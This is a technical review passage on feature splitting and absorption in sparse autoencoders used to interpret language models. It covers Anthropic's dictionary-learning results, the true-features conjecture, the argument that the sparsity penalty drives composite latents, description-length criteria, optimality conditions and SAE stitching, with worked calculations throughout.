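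The distinction is useful for predicting text. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0, so in each group of four base64 characters, the first three can each take only 32 values instead of 64. Nobody had looked for this distinction, and thebasepoint considered the ability to produce such surprises the true test of a new technique. The finding is some evidence that the larger dictionary had picked up real structure in the activations, though the theory of superposition did not predict which structure it would be.

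The three latents have similar directions. Their encoder weights, which determine when each latent fires, point further apart, which helps stop each from firing on another's inputs. As a result, a latent can look general but fail to fire on some of the inputs it seems to cover. A/1/2357 looks like a detector of base64 strings, except that it skips the single digits in them. Likewise, the main latent for Arabic script missed five examples of the prefix "al-" in a random sample, and another Arabic latent fired on exactly those five. Later researchers studied gaps like these under the name feature absorption.

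### Technical prose and the link between dictionaries

The smallest dictionary has three latents for tokens in technical writing. To find their successors in larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues compared when latents fire, using a measure called masked cosine similarity. For two latents f and g, it is

max [ cos(f, g) on tokens where f is active, cos(f, g) on tokens where g is active ]

where f and g stand for the latents' activations listed over many tokens. The team drew a link between two latents if the result exceeded about 0.4.

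Suppose a broad latent is active with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow latent is active with strength 1 on 25 of them. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.5, but on the narrow latent's 25 tokens their activations are identical, so the masked similarity is 1. Masked similarity is therefore high whenever one latent's tokens lie inside another's, as they should after a split.

The threshold is rather low. If all activations have the same strength, the similarity on the narrow latent's tokens is √q, where q is the share of those tokens on which the broad latent is also active. The broad latent then has to be active on only 16 per cent of them to reach a similarity of 0.4. The team chose the threshold to keep the diagram small enough to read while still showing some of its richness, so a link alone is not strong evidence that one latent came from another.

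Latents in one dictionary both split and merge to give the latents of the next, so the term "feature splitting" captures only part of the process. The links therefore do not form a tree. One likely reason is that a narrow latent often stands for a particular token in a particular context. Small dictionaries tend to have latents for the token or the context, and larger ones have latents for the combination. For example, a latent for "the" in physics belongs equally under a latent for "the" and one for physics. If each of those two covers half of its tokens, it scores 0.71 with both.

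The predictions became more specific along with the activations. Latent A/0/341 responds to "the" in mathematical prose and favours general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384 latents, a related latent for machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier", another for abstract algebra and topology favours "quotient" and "subgroup", and a third for gravitation and field theory favours "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", since the noun phrases that follow them differ slightly.

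Dictionary training uses only the activations, not their effect on the network's output, so the logit weights are a partly independent check. They show that the finer distinctions matter to the output, but not that the network has a separate unit for each one. Averaging the activations on every "the" in machine-learning papers would also give a direction that raises the logit for "dataset", because the network is predicting such words there. Critics have since argued that many split latents are composites of simpler features.

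Bricken and colleagues were uneasy about how many of these latents there were. Dictionary A/4 has over a hundred that respond mainly to "the", and they wrote that such features "are not what we expected to find". They conceded that the sparsity penalty might be producing them, but thought the network probably did use some of these combinations. If the network represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add their effects. The physics part would then still boost a word such as "oscillates", which is common in physics but rare after "the". A dedicated direction for "the" in physics can boost only the noun phrases that fit after "the" in physics text.

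### One latent for the letter P

Small dictionaries also contained latents that fired strongly on every instance of a single token and on nothing else. One such token is " P", a space and a capital P, which the tokenizer produces at the start of words such as "Pattern". Using neurons to represent this token seemed unnecessary, because the network can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without them.

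Feature splitting was a possible explanation. The larger dictionaries had many " P" latents, which fired in different contexts and favoured different continuations. On this view, the neurons were usefully distinguishing between contexts, but the small dictionary was too coarse to show it. The team found the narrower " P" latents by inspection, not by masked cosine similarity.

One of the team's controls complicates this explanation. They shuffled the entries in each of the trained network's weight matrices, which destroys what it has learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled network. This dictionary also had many single-token latents, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature", so such latents can appear without a family of learned features. The stronger evidence for the explanation is that the narrower " P" latents have different effects on the output.

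### The true-features conjecture

To explain this, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return some ideal set of features if the dictionary had unlimited size. These "true features" often come in clusters with similar directions. A dictionary with too few latents to represent each feature in a cluster separately represents the cluster with fewer, less specific latents.

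The conjecture was meant to explain several oddities. The single-token latents would be clusters that the dictionary had failed to separate, and the three base64 latents would be members of a cluster that it had begun to separate. If a small dictionary does summarize the true features, then getting its size exactly right matters less than it had seemed, and the summary could be very useful for a large model.

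Conjecture had also assumed a fixed set of features in its argument about dictionary size, but the true-features conjecture gives those features a particular arrangement. The team plotted the directions of the latents from the three smallest dictionaries together in two dimensions, using a method that tries to keep neighbours close. The base64 latents formed one cluster and the Arabic-script latents another, among many more clusters.

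Larger dictionaries kept producing more latents and rarer ones, and the researchers concluded that they probably hadn't found all the features of even this small network. Some of the growth must have come from features that smaller dictionaries had missed, rather than from splitting. The conjecture doesn't specify a dictionary size at which splitting should stop.

Towards Monosemanticity later suggests that some features might be manifolds, which are continuous ranges of directions instead of single ones. No finite list describes a manifold uniquely, and this might account for continued splitting. In that case there might be no correct number of features. The paper is open about this uncertainty, but because it doesn't fully commit to a fixed set of features, it has an explanation available whether or not splitting eventually stops.

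Chris Olah, one of the authors, returned to both difficulties in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that if a network represents midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, it may have a continuous representation of the week. Each direction in it would have a definite meaning but none would be special, so counting each as a feature would give infinitely many. The other difficulty is rarity. A dictionary with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features. He thought the rarest might be impossible to recover in practice, in which case the conjecture could be true even though nobody would ever see the complete list of features.

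A comment on the online post *do sparse autoencoders find true features* raises a more basic objection. With unlimited latents and data, an autoencoder can achieve perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity at once, for instance by giving every activation vector its own latent. The training loss would favour such a dictionary even though it would list inputs rather than features. The conjecture therefore seems to need a limit that it doesn't state, either on dictionary size or on what the encoder can pick out.

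### The missing dimension

Splitting also led Bricken and colleagues to write that their own theory was "missing an important dimension of the problem" because the toy models hadn't adequately covered features that are highly correlated and have similar effects on the output.

In their earlier isotropic superposition model, features were separate directions that repelled one another to reduce interference, and so ended up roughly evenly spaced. The clusters contradicted this model. The correlated features in *Toy Models of Superposition* were correlated in whether they were active but not in how strongly, and they had nothing like a shared effect on later predictions.

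The authors suspected that shared effects were the more important of the two. After a full stop, for example, the next token usually begins with a space and a capital letter. A network may have several features for full stops in different kinds of text, and all of them have to raise the probability of such tokens. If the network produces similar predictions through similar patterns of neuron activity, those features will have similar directions.

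This matters most for features that exclude each other, because merging them in a small dictionary helps little unless their directions are already similar. The letter and digit latents in base64 come close to this case, since a token that is a single digit isn't a letter. Token-by-token correlation can't put them in the same cluster, but shared effects could.

A rough calculation shows how strong this could be. Suppose that the letter feature raises the scores of all 64 base64 characters equally, and the digit feature equally raises those of the 54 that aren't digits. The cosine similarity of the two effects is √(54/64), or about 0.92. If the features' directions in the space of neurons are equally similar, a single latent midway between them loses only 4 per cent of each one's squared length, while a latent along one of them loses 16 per cent of the other's. Merging them would therefore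 make sense in a small dictionary, though separating them in a larger one could still reduce the reconstruction error a little.

Clustered latents have similar effects on the model's predictions, but this doesn't establish that the similar effects caused the clustering. In a one-layer model, the logit weights are almost a linear function of a latent's direction, so latents with similar directions will nearly always have similar effects, whatever made the directions similar. Very different patterns of neuron activity can also have the same effect, because the 512 neurons feed into a space of only 128 dimensions.

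### Words that help to reconstruct each other

Later work has dealt better with correlated features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses a toy model with realistic correlations. Each input is a bag of words, a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text, ignoring their order and number. A small autoencoder compresses this record into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. The features are known because they are the words, and their correlations come from real text.

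If word i has the direction wᵢ, and fᵢ is 1 when it is present and 0 when it isn't, the reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The sum in the middle is interference from other words, which the standard account treats as noise, and bᵢ is a learned offset.

With correlated words, interference can help instead. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.4 with the direction for "December", and that the offset is −0.4. If "Christmas" appears alone, its reconstructed value is 0.4, when it should be 1. If "December" appears too, the value rises to 0.8. If only "December" appears, the interference and the offset cancel, and the reconstruction correctly gives 0 for "Christmas". The similar directions therefore improve the reconstruction when the words occur together, and the ReLU prevents a false positive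 when they don't.

Prieto and colleagues found this with words related to the Beatles. The trained network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word present, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation samples containing "Beatles".

Clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms, formed when the network had only 200 dimensions. They were weaker with 800, but came back when the researchers trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The researchers reason that giving each of d features its own strong direction requires a total squared weight of about d, while a solution that uses the correlations to work within m dimensions needs only about m, which is much smaller. Language models also have a limited number of dimensions, and developers often train them with weight decay, so the same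 pressures may well produce clusters in them.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions also formed a circle. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, an arrangement also found in the earlier *Toy Models*. With twelve, every feature could have its own direction at right angles to the others.

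Elhage and colleagues had already observed that networks prefer positive interference between correlated features to negative interference, but Anthropic's May 2023 notes still described interference between features as something that "always seems harmful". The earlier experiments had used only simple groups of correlated features, which, according to Prieto and colleagues, collapse onto the same point when the data is compressed. In real text, correlations run across many words, and compression can leave those words close together but distinct.

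It is less clear how far this explains the splitting in Anthropic's model. Prieto and colleagues studied how features are arranged, not how dictionaries of different sizes divide up that arrangement. Their correlations are between words in the same passage, whereas "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics normally can't both describe one token. Their network also only reconstructs its input, so two words can't share an effect on any further prediction.

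They come closest to shared effects in another experiment, where a network learned the relative positions of pairs of American cities. The network arranged the cities as on a map, although no cities were correlated in the data. Neighbouring cities usually require similar answers, which fits the idea that similar effects lead to similar directions. But the researchers describe the result as two continuous features, the coordinates, and superposition isn't needed to explain it. If some of the clusters in a language model are like this map, a larger dictionary might keep dividing them more finely without getting closer to a set of true features.

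### What the theory had implied

The most general result is that broad latents in a small dictionary are replaced by narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Researchers could have predicted this from the theory that existed before October 2023, at least for features that occur together. They could also have used that theory to expect that a large enough dictionary would return a fixed set of features.

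The theory had not implied the clusters. If anything, the evenly spaced features of the isotropic model suggested there would be none. The theory also had not implied that a network with 512 neurons would yield over a hundred latents for "the", or that the links between dictionaries would merge as well as split. The particular distinctions within base64 came from the tokenizer and the encoding, so no theory of superposition could have predicted them.

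Bricken and colleagues added the shared effects after seeing the data, along with the dense clusters of true features that these effects were supposed to produce, so splitting itself is little evidence for either. The assumption about shared effects could be checked separately, because it implies that two features that respond to quite different text but lead to the same predictions should have similar directions, even though the 512 neurons leave plenty of room for them to differ. The bag-of-words experiments can't test this, because the explanation they support depends on which words occur together.

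## The sparsity penalty as a rival explanation

Bricken and colleagues had conceded that the sparsity penalty might be producing some of their narrow latents. In February 2024, Demian Till developed this possibility into a rival explanation in the online post *do sparse autoencoders find true features*. Till argued that an autoencoder can lower its training loss by using latents for common combinations of features, even if the network represents only the individual features.

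Till's example has two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare. Ideally, a dictionary of three latents would have one for each feature. It could instead have one latent for each common feature alone and one for both together. Inputs with both features then activate one latent instead of two, which lowers the penalty. The rare feature has no latent, but if it is rare enough, leaving it out adds less to the loss than the composite latent removes.

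Anthropic's many latents for "the" could have arisen in the same way. Suppose the network has separate features for the token "the", for mathematical prose and for topology. A small dictionary might have a composite latent for "the" in mathematics, because that combination is common. A larger dictionary has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology. The latents become narrower while the network's features stay the same. If the true-features conjecture is right, the network instead has a dedicated feature for "the" in topology.

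Both accounts predict that related latents will have similar directions, so finding such similarity doesn't help us choose between them. Suppose the parts of a composite are orthogonal and equally strong. The composites for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics share one of their two parts, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. The composites for "the" in topology and "the" in algebra share two of their three parts, so theirs is 0.67. Finer composites are therefore closer together, as the latents in Anthropic's clusters were. One reader of Till's post checked a dictionary for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and found that the dictionary's directions were much less orthogonal than random ones, which both accounts also predict.

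### What a composite latent saves

In the earlier example with the vector (3, 4), a composite latent lowered the loss on a single input. Whether it lowers the loss overall depends on the average over all inputs. Let A and B be independent features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each present on 10 per cent of inputs with a strength of 1. When both are present, the activation vector is (1, 1). Two separate latents reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, so L1 is 2. A composite latent with direction (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs it equally well with a single activation of √2, so L1 is about 1.41.

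The encoder has to switch off the separate latents when both features are present. These weights, adapted from a comment on Till's post, do that:

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

f₃ = ReLU(√2 x₁ + √2 x₂ − √2)

On (1, 0) only f₁ is active, on (0, 1) only f₂, and on (1, 1) only f₃.

| Features present | Share of inputs | L1, two latents | L1, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 81% | 0 | 0 |
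| A only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1% | 2 | 1.41 |
| average | | 0.200 | 0.194 |

The average saving is only about 0.006, but the reconstruction is perfect either way, so nothing in the loss counts against the composite.

The composite needs a spare latent. If the dictionary has only two latents and the composite replaces the one for B, the closest the dictionary can get to (0, 1) is (½, ½), with a squared error of 0.5. This adds 0.045 to the average error. With λ = 0.1, the lower penalty offsets only about 0.003 of that. A dictionary with no spare latent should therefore keep A and B separate, and the composite should appear only when the dictionary grows.

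A spare latent could also go to a feature that the dictionary has missed. If a third feature of strength 1 is present on a fraction q of inputs, giving it a latent lowers the loss by about 0.9q, while the composite lowers it by about 0.0006. The composite therefore lowers the loss more if the third feature appears on fewer than about one input in 1,500. Elhage and colleagues expected language models to have many features far rarer than that. A thousand common features form 499,500 pairs, so a dictionary could add many composites before it represented the rare features. Correlation between A and B increases the saving, which would be eight times as large if they occurred together on 8 per cent of inputs instead of 1 per cent.

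Switching to a different sparsity rule doesn't obviously help. In the example, the average L0 also falls, from 0.20 to 0.19. *C²R* (2026) proves, for two latents, that both an L1 penalty and a rule that keeps only the k largest activations favour splitting and absorption over separate latents when the reconstruction is equally good. Shi and colleagues summarise a more extreme case from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). On data with two true components, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

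### Toy dictionaries that learned combinations

In the comments on Till's post, another researcher described a small autoencoder trained on data with orthogonal features. It learned none of the features separately. The researcher offered this as a proof of concept and didn't claim that larger models would do the same.

Three weeks after the post, other researchers tested the idea in a toy network with two hidden dimensions. Each input combined one feature from each of two pairs, x₁ or x₂ with y₁ or y₂, as a picture might combine a colour with a shape. The network stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along the other. The autoencoders trained on its activations mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations such as x₂ with y₁. When the two features in an input always had equal strength, only one of five autoencoders found any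 of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, nearly all the autoencoders learned the diagonals, across a range of learning rates and penalties.

Readers objected that nothing in the data showed which features the experimenters had in mind. The autoencoders receive only points in a plane, and infinitely many pairs of axes describe the same points. When the features have equal strengths, every point lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are arguably the true features of that dataset. The experimenters accepted this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

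The objection is weaker when the strengths vary independently. The points then fill a square evenly, and its sides run parallel to the original axes, so a method that looked for independent strengths could have recovered those axes. The L1 penalty favors the diagonals instead. Describing a point along the axes gives a penalty of |x| + |y|, which averages 1, while describing it along the diagonals gives √2 times the larger of |x| and |y|, which averages 0.94. Variance is the same in every direction, so this preference comes from the penalty, as Till had argued.

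In a third version, three-quarters of the inputs contained just one feature. The autoencoders found the original features more often, though still not reliably. But with a dictionary of four latents, the axes now have a lower average L1 than the diagonals (0.63 against 0.77). The remaining composites must therefore come from training that got stuck, so they don't support Till's claim about the loss.

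As a remedy, Till had proposed penalising latents for having similar directions. The penalty made no difference in this toy network. A reader tried it on a one-layer language model with a dictionary of 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 18 active latents per token instead of 17. Till had suggested that a large drop would count against the assumption that the network's features are nearly orthogonal. The small drop mildly supports that assumption, but a dictionary with 16 times as many latents as there are neurons can probably describe the same activations in many ways.

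### When a combination earns its latent

The penalty favours a composite whenever a latent is available, so it doesn't distinguish useful combinations from accidental ones. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes a stricter criterion, minimum description length, under which the best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits to record which latents are active and how strongly. Anthropic's May 2023 notes had proposed a similar measure.

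For a latent that is either on or off, and on with probability p, the average cost per input is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If A and B are present with probabilities p_A and p_B, and together with probability p_AB, separate latents need

H(p_A) + H(p_B)

bits, while three mutually exclusive latents need

H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

In the example above, the separate latents need 0.938 bits and the exclusive ones need 0.954, so the composite increases the number of bits even though it lowers both L0 and L1. It reduces the number of bits only when A and B occur together on more than about 2.5 per cent of inputs. That is two and a half times the rate expected by chance, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16.

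The criterion also limits the size of the whole dictionary. Recording L0 active latents from a dictionary of D takes at most about L0 × (b + log₂ D) bits, where b is the number of bits per activation. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active at 7 bits each, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly takes 5,376. A dictionary could instead have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but identifying it would take nearly 2,000 bits, for a total of about 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The GPT-2 dictionary has the shortest description with either figure, but the correction moves the one-latent-per-text dictionary from last place to second, ahead of sending the activations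 directly. The comparison is a little unfair because the GPT-2 dictionary is the only one of the three that loses information.

They also tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Dictionaries with few latents learned small fragments of digits. Very large and sparse ones learned latents that resembled whole digits from the training set. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes.

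These results support using description length to choose a dictionary for people to read. They don't show which units the network uses, since it may compute with a combination that takes extra bits to describe.

### One condition for splitting and absorption

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, June 2026) gives a more general theory. It derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever data it describes. The analysis ignores the encoder and assumes that every input gets the best possible activations. A dictionary can't be optimal if a small change to it would then lower the loss.

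The main condition concerns what the other latents do while a given latent is off. They have to vary widely enough on those inputs, and how widely depends on the angles between the directions. In its full form, the condition requires a list of numbers calculated from the angles to lie inside the convex hull of the other latents' rescaled activations, meaning the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For two latents d and e that are sometimes off together, it reduces to

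1 − cos θ ≤ (largest activation of e while d is off) / (average activation of e)

where θ is the angle between their directions. The same must hold with d and e exchanged.

Independent features pass this test easily. In the earlier example, B's largest activation while A is off is 1 and its average is 0.1, so the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side cannot exceed 2, so A and B pass whatever the angle between them.

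This is consistent with the finding that a composite lowers the loss, because that composite used a spare latent, for which Dorrell derives a separate condition. With the loss as defined earlier, a spare latent can't lower the loss as long as no input's reconstruction error is longer than λ/2. If λ = 0.1, the penalty shrinks activations of 1 to 0.95. An input with only A has an error of length 0.05, exactly at the limit. An input with both features has an error of (0.05, 0.05), whose length is 0.071, so a spare latent along (1, 1)/√2 lowers the loss. Independent features are therefore stable as long as the dictionary has no spare latents.

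Nested features aren't stable even then. Dorrell's example is "dog" and "labrador". No input contains a labrador without containing a dog, so the largest activation of "labrador" while "dog" is off is zero. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents can't both be in an optimal dictionary unless they have the same direction.

The earlier arithmetic shows why. Suppose every dog contributes (1, 0) to the activation vector and a labrador also contributes (0, 1), so a labrador gives (1, 1). Separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" have an L1 of 2 on that input. Because the labrador feature never appears without the dog feature, the "labrador" latent can take the direction (1, 1)/√2 without making any other reconstruction worse, and the "dog" latent can stay off. This reduces the L1 to √2 without needing a spare latent. The "dog" latent now fires on every dog except labradors, which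 is feature absorption.

Splitting does the same for the whole family, giving each breed its own latent and removing the general "dog" latent. In Dorrell's account, absorption is a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "a dog of none of the other breeds". Absorption and splitting both turn nested features into mutually exclusive ones. These are stable if their directions are at right angles, or at any angles if they are all off on at least half the inputs. So even if a network represents "base64" and "ASCII text in base64" as a general feature and a special case, an optimal dictionary won't show them that way.

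Other papers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. *A is for Absorption* (2024) had already argued that an autoencoder fails to recover features that form a hierarchy, even if each is sparse and corresponds to a single direction. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) connects absorption to partial minima, points where neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed. In its example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to the other three dog breeds.

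Dorrell tested the two-latent condition on an existing dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated it on text like the training data. Applying the same dictionary to other layers produced 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6 and 3 at layer 10, all between nested latents. Eighteen of the 22 violations at layer 6 involved the same general latent. At layer 8, this latent was active on 6 to 38 per cent of tokens near the start of a text, but at layer 6 it was active on all of them. Other latents that fire only near the start were therefore nested inside it at layer 6.

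The clean result at layer 8 is weaker evidence than 14 million pairs might suggest, because the condition depends on the largest activation. A single token on which the narrow latent fires without the general one can be enough for a pair to pass. The violations at other layers show that passing isn't automatic and that nested latents appear when the activations are unlike those used in training. This fits the idea that training had removed nested latents.

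### How far splitting could go without superposition

Dorrell's answer is essentially that splitting continues if latents are unlimited. Whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent in that input's direction could reconstruct it with a smaller total activation, just as a straight line between two points is shorter than a detour. Giving each input its own latent is therefore always among the best solutions.

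Inputs that lie in the same direction from the decoder's offset can share a latent, though, so splitting can stop earlier. The example with A and B has only three such directions, so three latents are enough. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. But if the strengths of A and B vary independently, their combinations point in a continuous range of directions, and no finite number of latents is enough. Ordinary autoencoders may not achieve very close approximations either, because, as Till pointed out in the comments, a one-layer encoder can't always keep a latent from firing on nearby directions unless all the inputs have the same length.

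*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identifies a related cause of splitting in features that have more than one dimension. If fewer latents can be active at once than the feature has dimensions, the dictionary has to split the feature into many directions to keep the error low. For example, if a feature's values lie on a circle, as the days of the week might, four latents can reconstruct every point exactly when two can be active at once. If only one can be active, it takes 32 latents to keep the squared error below 1 per cent.

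None of these derivations requires superposition. In the worked example, two features lie at right angles in two dimensions, so they don't interfere with each other. Dorrell's conditions apply to any set of vectors and don't depend on how many features the network has relative to its dimensions. Dorrell also writes that it remains unclear whether superposition accurately describes how neural networks represent information.

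The sparsity penalty leads us to expect splitting whether or not a network uses superposition, so observing splitting barely changes the odds in favour of superposition. Till published this explanation after Anthropic's result, but the loss function had been public since 2022. Superposition is still indirectly relevant, because it is the main reason researchers train dictionaries with more latents than dimensions.

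However, the sparsity penalty can't explain why the activations contained a distinction between base64 strings that encode readable text and those that don't. The penalty rewards dividing activations along whatever directions they contain, and this distinction came from the network and its data. It could be a dedicated feature for text in base64 or a combination of a base64 feature and something else. The loss would favour giving it a latent in either case.

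### Could the network use the composites?

A composite latent could still correspond to something the network uses. Bricken and colleagues argue that a dedicated direction for "the" in physics would help the network avoid predicting "oscillates" straight after "the", and this can be tested. If the composite's direction is just the sum of the directions for "the" and for physics, its direct effect on a linear readout is the sum of their effects. If the network has computed the combination, subtracting both directions should leave a remainder, and removing that remainder should make "oscillates" more likely after "the".

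This requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Showing that a latent fires on a well-defined set of inputs isn't enough. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that correlational measures are generally insufficient to show that features can be steered independently. Even features that affect separate subspaces may influence concepts other than their own.

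The interventions described so far don't favour the split latents much. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* compares sparse autoencoders with dictionaries built from attributes the researchers chose in advance, using a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. The autoencoders found interpretable latents for the task, but these controlled the model less well than the chosen attributes did. The researchers also observed what they call over-splitting of binary features.

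Another approach is to train the autoencoder to preserve the network's output instead of just rebuilding its activations. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), dictionaries trained this way had directions that were closer to orthogonal in almost all comparisons, which the researchers interpret as less splitting. If so, the network can probably produce its output without some of the distinctions found in ordinary dictionaries. But orthogonality is an indirect measure of splitting, and the researchers suspect orthogonality depends largely on how sparse a dictionary is and how well it preserves the output.

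Shi and colleagues point out, in favour of composites, that a dictionary can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. If a network has combined two features, a dictionary that keeps them separate would match the data better but describe the network less accurately. Toy experiments that score a dictionary only against the experimenter's list can't detect this.

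The idea of a fixed set of features also has a defence that doesn't rely on composites. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a network's features are basic parts and derive that larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort, but describing a tree without a sidewalk then requires a second invented word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would make better use of a small vocabulary.

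The argument works for small vocabularies, for the same reason that a two-latent dictionary keeps A and B separate. It doesn't cover spare latents, because the theory's assumptions largely rule out the problems they could cause. Peng and colleagues require that no small set of directions in a dictionary can nearly cancel out. The directions of A, B and their composite cancel exactly, since A + B − √2 × (A + B)/√2 = 0, so a dictionary containing all three fails this requirement if two or more latents may be active at once. Their loss also has no sparsity penalty. It allows as many active latents as an input can have features, so using fewer doesn't lower the loss.

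Their measurements don't depend on these assumptions. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. In three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), the dictionaries recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general features became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then came back, as the theory had predicted. Till's argument gives no reason to expect that return, and under an L1 penalty Dorrell's condition would rule out an optimal dictionary with both the general feature and its special cases.

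## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes latent by latent

A dictionary that is too small can merge features or leave some out, so the new latents in a larger dictionary may either split old latents or represent features that were missing. Anthropic found examples of splitting in its one-layer model, but a few examples don't show what share of a larger dictionary's latents are of each kind.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

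Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They took activations from the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, halfway through the network. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents and used the same sparsity penalty. On a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 per cent of latents in the smallest dictionary never activated, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, leaving roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents.

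One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, with similar directions and more specific meanings. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with directions close to these. The smallest had nothing comparable there, and its nearest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

Larger dictionaries both split existing latents and add latents for new concepts. The San Francisco family grew elevenfold while the number of live latents grew by a factor of about 11.4. If every latent had split at that rate, the largest dictionary would have had almost no room for new concepts. Other families must have grown more slowly, and San Francisco may be an unusually good example of splitting. Templeton and colleagues didn't count how often each kind of change occurred.

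### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

They measured which concepts get a latent of their own. For each concept, they gave the network a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description was specific to the concept, so a latent for mid-century physicists "such as" Feynman didn't count.

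Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents. That is slightly less than once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

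Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that this reflects Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

This result fits one of the possible cases Conjecture listed in 2022, a dictionary containing only the most common features. It doesn't show whether the new latents fill gaps or come from splits. A latent for a rare element could represent something the smaller dictionary had missed, it could have split off from a latent for chemical elements in general, or it could be a composite. In each case the latent reduces the training loss in proportion to how often it is active, so we should expect a frequency threshold in all three.

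Information can also be present without a dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. They found latents for only about 60 per cent of London boroughs in the largest dictionary, although Claude could list every borough. Some of the others may have been represented by combinations of latents.

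Training may also matter as much as size here. If an autoencoder needs a certain number of examples of a concept before it can learn a latent for it, then learning rare concepts requires more training data, however many latents are available. The largest dictionary had over 20 million unused latents.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, devised a more direct test, which they call SAE stitching. It relies on the fact that a reconstruction is just a sum of contributions from individual latents. Researchers can therefore move a latent from one dictionary to another, provided that both describe the same place in the same network:

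x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ (latents kept from the small dictionary) + Σ gⱼeⱼ (latents inserted from the large one)

If inserting a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent supplies something the small dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the small dictionary was already supplying most of the same thing, and the stitched dictionary now adds it twice.

Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues use the similarity of directions as a shortcut:

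1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any direction in the smaller one. (Conjecture's MMCS was an average of such best matches.)
2. Call the latent novel if this similarity is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.
3. Insert the novel latents one at a time.
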